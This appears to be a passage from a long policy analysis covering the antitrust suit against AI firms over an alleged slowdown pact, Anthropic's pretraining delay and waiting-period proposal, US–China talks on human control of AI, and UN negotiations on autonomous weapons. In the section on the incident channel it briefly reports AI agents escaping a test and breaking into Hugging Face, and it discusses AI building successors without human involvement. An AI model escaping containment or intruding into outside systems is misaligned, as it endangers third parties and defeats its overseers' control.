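On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of subscriptions. They want a court order against the alleged agreement, as well as damages, which are tripled under American competition law. For instance, if 50 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion.

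*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They allege that the companies made a deal that they "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

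The subscribers also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, other companies with legal doubts would learn not to request waivers. Lehane's remark is better evidence because it describes actual contact between rivals, but joint work on safety is not the same as a promise to improve products more slowly. The subscribers will have to show such a promise, since rivals who act alike without an agreement do not break section 1. They would also have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without a slowdown, which nobody outside the companies can do.

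The case is at an early stage. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that no judge had allowed the four to represent all subscribers by 3 October. No ruling has been reported since. Even a weak case could lead a company's lawyers to advise it to stop talking to its rivals until the case is over.

### What competition lawyers recommend

Felstead would prefer Congress to change the law. A 1993 statute already directs courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a joint project can limit damages to the actual loss. The statute does not protect agreements to restrict output, so he suggests adding an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking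 competition law.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act faster by publishing guidance. They published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

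Their caution is sensible, because a broad exemption would let the largest AI companies discuss much more than safety. But guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because it covers only what the government will do, and private citizens can still sue. For an actual slowdown, the clearest solution is a law that requires one, since a company that obeys it has not conspired with anybody. The law would also bind rivals who never wanted to join.

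### The November essay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believed companies could build AI safely. He proposed five principles for a law and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime.

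| Principle | Proposed rule for frontier companies | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins; disclose serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; government power to block a model | Submits its Risk Reports to outside review |
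| Embedded evaluators | Access roughly like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security keep up | Has delayed its next model and paused general release of new frontier models |

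Amodei also wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Under his proposal, companies that complied with it would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, which answers part of Sacks's complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but doubted Amodei's broader assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He thought Anthropic's idea of good practice was still far from adequate.

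Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had decided to require better alignment and stronger protection of the model's weights than it then had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

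Anthropic is holding new frontier models back from general release until its filters against misuse improve. The delay probably costs it revenue, but it does not stop the company's own researchers from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei proposed the waiting period to address this.

### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build something better still. Amodei describes a range of cases. At the mild end, models write code that filters training data, as they have done at AI companies for several years. At the other end, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should try it.

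A ban would have to distinguish AI that helps with research from AI that takes it over, and nobody has found an obvious place to draw that line. A waiting period avoids this problem. For a fixed time, researchers must do capabilities research with the old model, though they may use the new one for other purposes. This gives people time to look for hidden faults in the new model before it influences its successor.

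The wait also matters more as the cycle speeds up. If a company needs 200 days to produce each new generation, a 14-day wait is 7% of the cycle, but if AI shortens the cycle to 20 days, it is 70%. The real slowdown would be smaller than these percentages because work continues with the older model. The wait also applies to every generation, whereas a delayed training run happens once.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

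| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to improve its models in steps too small to count. Anthropic's version covers each model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic presumably decides which ones do.

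Lifland and his colleagues welcomed the wait but wanted a longer one. They would also rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. One advantage of a cap is that inspectors can measure computing power. Applying a threshold requires judging whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough, questions that Anthropic's own tests have repeatedly failed to settle.

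### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic risked nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

The AI Futures Project, however, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thought the true figure was slightly higher. Both claims can be right, because Amodei was measuring when Anthropic's next product will be ready, while the forecasters were estimating when AI will become dangerous. The timing of dangerous AI depends on all the research that companies do, most of which continued during the delay.

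Suppose, to use an invented figure, that getting its next model six weeks late slows Anthropic's research by 6% during those weeks. The company then loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. Customers may still wait six weeks for the model, and a rival can win them over in that time. Anthropic may recover some of that time, because the January run can use whatever its researchers learned in November and December.

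Amodei's September argument for coordination is still a good one. A single company can sacrifice a lot to give the world very little extra time. Even if Anthropic stopped all its research, it could delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead, because the next company would get there soon afterwards.

The estimate of two to three days leaves out how Anthropic uses the six-week delay. If it makes its weights much harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, also noted that Anthropic had decided to move a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company for longer than the delay does.

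Anthropic's claim that it sacrificed six weeks is harder to verify. Another commenter asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining a model and planned to spend those weeks refining it anyway. Anthropic had not published the stricter standard before applying it, and outsiders did not know the original schedule. Amodei made the claim under his own name less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, so a false claim could be expensive. The embedded evaluators could settle the matter by confirming the old start date and checking what Anthropic's computers did in December. For now, almost all the evidence for the sacrifice comes from Anthropic. The 14-day wait will be easier to judge, because Anthropic announced it in advance.

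### Whether rivals have followed

No rival had publicly matched the delay by 5 December, but they had only had five days to respond. OpenAI had paused earlier, in August and September, after accidents. Dearnaley thought OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by about as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, the gap between the two companies may have changed little.

Anthropic has often justified staying at the frontier by arguing that less careful rivals would get there anyway. That argument becomes weaker if rivals slow down when the leader does, so the coming months will test it. But a rival that wanted to follow Anthropic's example would have to announce its decision carefully, because if it publicly presented its own six-week delay as an answer to Amodei, the subscribers' lawyers could cite the announcement as another acceptance of his offer.

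## The race between states and agreements on human control

Amodei made coordination with China the last of his three steps, and wanted it only to the extent that each side could verify what the other was doing. Many American executives and officials cite China as a reason not to slow down at all, and Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. Yet both governments say that AI must serve people.

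### The American plan and the Chinese initiative

The Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan promises that victory will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing", along with prosperity and security for Americans. This interprets serving human ends as benefiting people, but only the people of one country. The plan treats human control mostly as a technical problem, and calls for research into it partly because armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

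China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for a "people-centered approach" and asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to the limits the United States had placed a year earlier on sales of advanced chips to China. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published its own action plan, which describes AI as a potential "international public good".

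The Chinese wording is closer to interpreting the principle as human control, but China is also racing to deploy AI. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Each government has tied the principle to its own interests. Washington holds that people benefit if America wins the race, while Beijing holds that they benefit if America stops withholding chips.

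Neither document binds the government that wrote it. Trump can replace his plan at any time, and China's initiative is a diplomatic proposal with no compliance test or sanction. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that serve the public and require them to uphold "core socialist values", but they don't restrain the army or the ruling party. In the United States, a defence law of December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a nuclear launch requires positive human action, but Congress attached no penalty to it.

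In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat, objects to the idea of winning the AI race because AI improves continuously and has no finish line, whereas the space race had milestones such as the moon landing. He is probably right about most civilian uses, since a hospital in Ohio loses nothing when one in Wuhan gets better software. Talk of a finish line may also encourage recklessness, as Han and colleagues suggested. Scott's argument is weaker for military uses, because an army with worse drones can lose a war while the technology is still improving.

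### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi discussed AI in 2024, and Trump and Xi did so twice in the autumn of 2026. The results look less substantial in writing than in the headlines.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in separate accounts with matching wording |
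| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The United States announced it |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump, without details |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

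The 2024 agreement, from a meeting in Lima, is the closest thing to a joint text. Nobody signed anything, but both governments published the same point, so neither can easily deny having made it. The agreement also required little of them, since no leader wants to give up the power to start or avoid a nuclear war. The best-known argument for keeping people involved comes from the Cold War. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it was a false alarm.

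However, the agreement covers only the decision, and Petrov's job was to assess the information that others would use to decide. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had promised more broadly to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Suppose an AI system warns a president, with 95% confidence, that 40 missiles are on their way, and that he has six minutes to decide. He still makes the decision, which satisfies the Lima wording, but he may be no better at doubting the system than the volunteers who followed biased hiring recommendations.

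The incident channel, which Axios reported in September 2026, could be useful without either side giving anything up. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing within the hour that it was an accident. But the channel would work only if the other side answered, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An earlier attempt at an AI dialogue produced one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and no joint statement.

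The Shenzhen talks of November 2026 are harder to assess. The Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, nearly repeats the 2023 initiative, so on that account Xi conceded nothing new. Bessent's version would go much further than Lima, because it covers all military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, "take part" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that he approved the battle plan a week earlier.

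The United States and China have also been inconsistent about voluntary declarations. Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and others have held the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* records that China endorsed the first declaration but not the second, which more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. These texts had no legal force, so the consequences of signing were mostly political.

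### What counts as human control of a weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

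"Meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, is the usual name for what an autonomous weapon might lack. A person can have such control without approving each strike. Suppose a commander sends a tank-hunting drone over four square kilometres of empty desert for 20 minutes. She knows what is there and can predict fairly well what the drone will do. If she sends the same drone over 400 square kilometres of farmland for a day, it may meet tractors, refugees and a tank crew trying to surrender. She launches the drone the same way both times, but controls the outcome only in the desert. An operator who must decide on 60 targets an hour from blurred images may have less control than she had there, even though he confirms every strike.

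Diplomats have tried to turn this idea into rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. An expert group began work in 2024 on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. By March 2026 its working text used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The flexible wording makes sense because desert and farmland call for different limits, but it leaves each army to judge what is appropriate.

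The group's draft of July 2026 was more specific. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the main provisions. States could not use an autonomous weapon if they were unable to anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. They would have to test such weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and make sure that they worked predictably and that people could trace and explain what they did. The draft also contained practical measures for keeping human judgement and control. The ICRC considered this a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two more rules:

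- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A machine could easily fail to recognise that a soldier was wounded or giving up.
- A restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes.

The text had already become weaker before the final session, having lost the restriction on objects that earlier drafts included. On 5 September the members agreed on a report that defined lethal autonomous weapons (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down".

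### Who wants a treaty and who resists

Most states want some kind of rule. At the General Assembly, 164 states supported an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the ICRC, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives almost the same number for 2026. These resolutions are not binding. The United States voted for the 2023 text but against its successor in 2025, a loss that matters much more to the campaign than the totals suggest.

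Support for an actual treaty has grown faster. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, a step that CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* called a breakthrough. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. During the November conference, the campaign put the number at 98, but that figure is not directly comparable because it includes states that were only open to a binding agreement.

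CIVICUS Lens names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as persistent obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons. The American and Russian governments argue that the laws of war already cover these weapons. They have a point, because an army that releases a weapon it cannot aim is already breaking the law, whether or not the weapon uses AI. But existing law mostly applies to the attack itself and doesn't specify how much a commander must know before activating the weapon. Supporters of a treaty also argue that the law places duties on states and people, not on machines, so it can be hard to say who is responsible when software picks the wrong target.

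China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it later defined a weapon as unacceptable only if it has five traits together: it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still build almost anything it might plausibly want.

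The legal argument probably matters less than the advantage these weapons offer. Armies jam the radio links of enemy drones, and a drone that needs human approval to attack can't do so once it loses its link. If jamming cut off 70 of every 100 drones, an army that required approval would lose 70 attacks that a less careful enemy could still make. The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare fits this pattern.

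Nobody outside the armed forces knows how common such attacks are. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* cites the Future of Life Institute's count of about 200 autonomous systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. According to the institute's data, Russian forces have also deployed some 3,000 Veter drones, which can find and attack targets by themselves. The institute campaigns for a ban. A person may still guide a drone that can attack by itself, so these figures don't measure how often drones attack independently. Activists told the Associated Press in November that drones had done so in some cases but that the practice was not yet widespread.

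### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). By the time the CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the campaigners were only trying to get negotiations started. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to do so. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block the proposal.

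The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol early in the week, but by Thursday evening every important part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed. Over Friday night the supporters gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained a promise to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

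Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But the outcome he describes matches other reports. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough.

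The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One reason for optimism is that the experts now have to write an instrument rather than just list its elements. But Russia or the United States can still veto it in 2028, and the weapons will have had two more years to spread.

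Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with the Ottawa ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but it would leave out the countries that matter most, and members might leave if they felt threatened by a rival that hadn't joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion.

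### Blinding lasers

The CCW's record gives some grounds for optimism, because in October 1995 its members agreed by the same consensus rule to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. That year a Chinese state company was advertising such a weapon at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could carry, which the Pentagon cancelled at about the time of the agreement. China, Russia and eventually the United States all joined the ban. No army has made blinding lasers a normal part of war, though there have been isolated accusations, mostly about lasers aimed at pilots.

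The ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held, even without inspectors, because governments had little to gain by cheating. Smoke, fog and protective goggles all weaken a laser, and a soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot him instead. The ban also left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily. And governments had reason to fear the weapon being used against their own soldiers, since thousands of young veterans would have come home blind.

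### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors either. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, and at almost the same time it began a huge secret expansion of its biological weapons programme. From 1973 Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, employed tens of thousands of people to work on plague, smallpox and anthrax.

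In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

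The United States, by contrast, gave up its offensive biological weapons programme under President Nixon in 1969, before there was a treaty, and kept to that decision without any assurance about the Soviet Union. This was a small sacrifice, since Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable on the battlefield and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet planners saw more value in biological weapons, and some of their scientists assumed that the Americans were secretly continuing too. This false belief helped to justify breaking the later treaty, and nobody could correct it without inspections.

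### Which of these AI resembles

The answer depends on which use of AI a treaty would limit.

| | Military value | Ease of verification | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Hard to inspect, but mass use would leave visible victims | Low |
| Biological weapons | Disputed; Soviet planners thought it high | Very hard, since vaccine plants use similar equipment | Low for a state with nuclear weapons |
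| AI that decides on a nuclear launch | Low | Very hard | Low |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Very hard, since software makes the difference | High where the enemy jams radio links |
| Training of frontier AI | Potentially very high | Possible in part, since large runs need large data centres | Very high |

The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches most resembles the laser ban. Outsiders can't inspect another country's command system, but they hardly need to, because no government gains much by cheating. The danger is that AI gradually takes over warning and advising, which the Lima wording does not cover.

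Autonomous weapons look more like biological weapons, and in some ways they are harder to control by agreement. The same drone can strike with or without human approval depending on one setting, so inspecting it one day would reveal little about how it was used the next. Tamper-proof records of each strike would help, and the traceability requirement in the July draft was a step towards them, but armies will not readily show such records to an enemy. Armies also have more reason to want autonomous weapons than biological ones. Releasing plague may infect an army's own troops, whereas drones have proved useful in Ukraine every day for years.

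Governments could still agree on a narrow rule, such as China's proposed ban on weapons that nobody can switch off. It would probably hold, for the same reason the laser ban has, but it would prevent very little. The ICRC's proposed ban on machines that target people would prevent far more, but armies at war want such machines and would have a strong reason to break it.

Frontier AI is the most valuable of these technologies, and states would give up the most by limiting it, which would normally make an agreement hopeless. But a large training run is harder to hide than work on germ weapons, because it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a city. Satellites can find the buildings, and inspectors could count the chips and check roughly how heavily they were being used. They would find it much harder to tell what a model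 was for, or whether someone had copied it to another site. Still, they might notice a forbidden training run within months, while Biopreparat stayed hidden for about sixteen years. Both governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable buildings, which is a far larger concession than the dialogue and incident channel announced in September.
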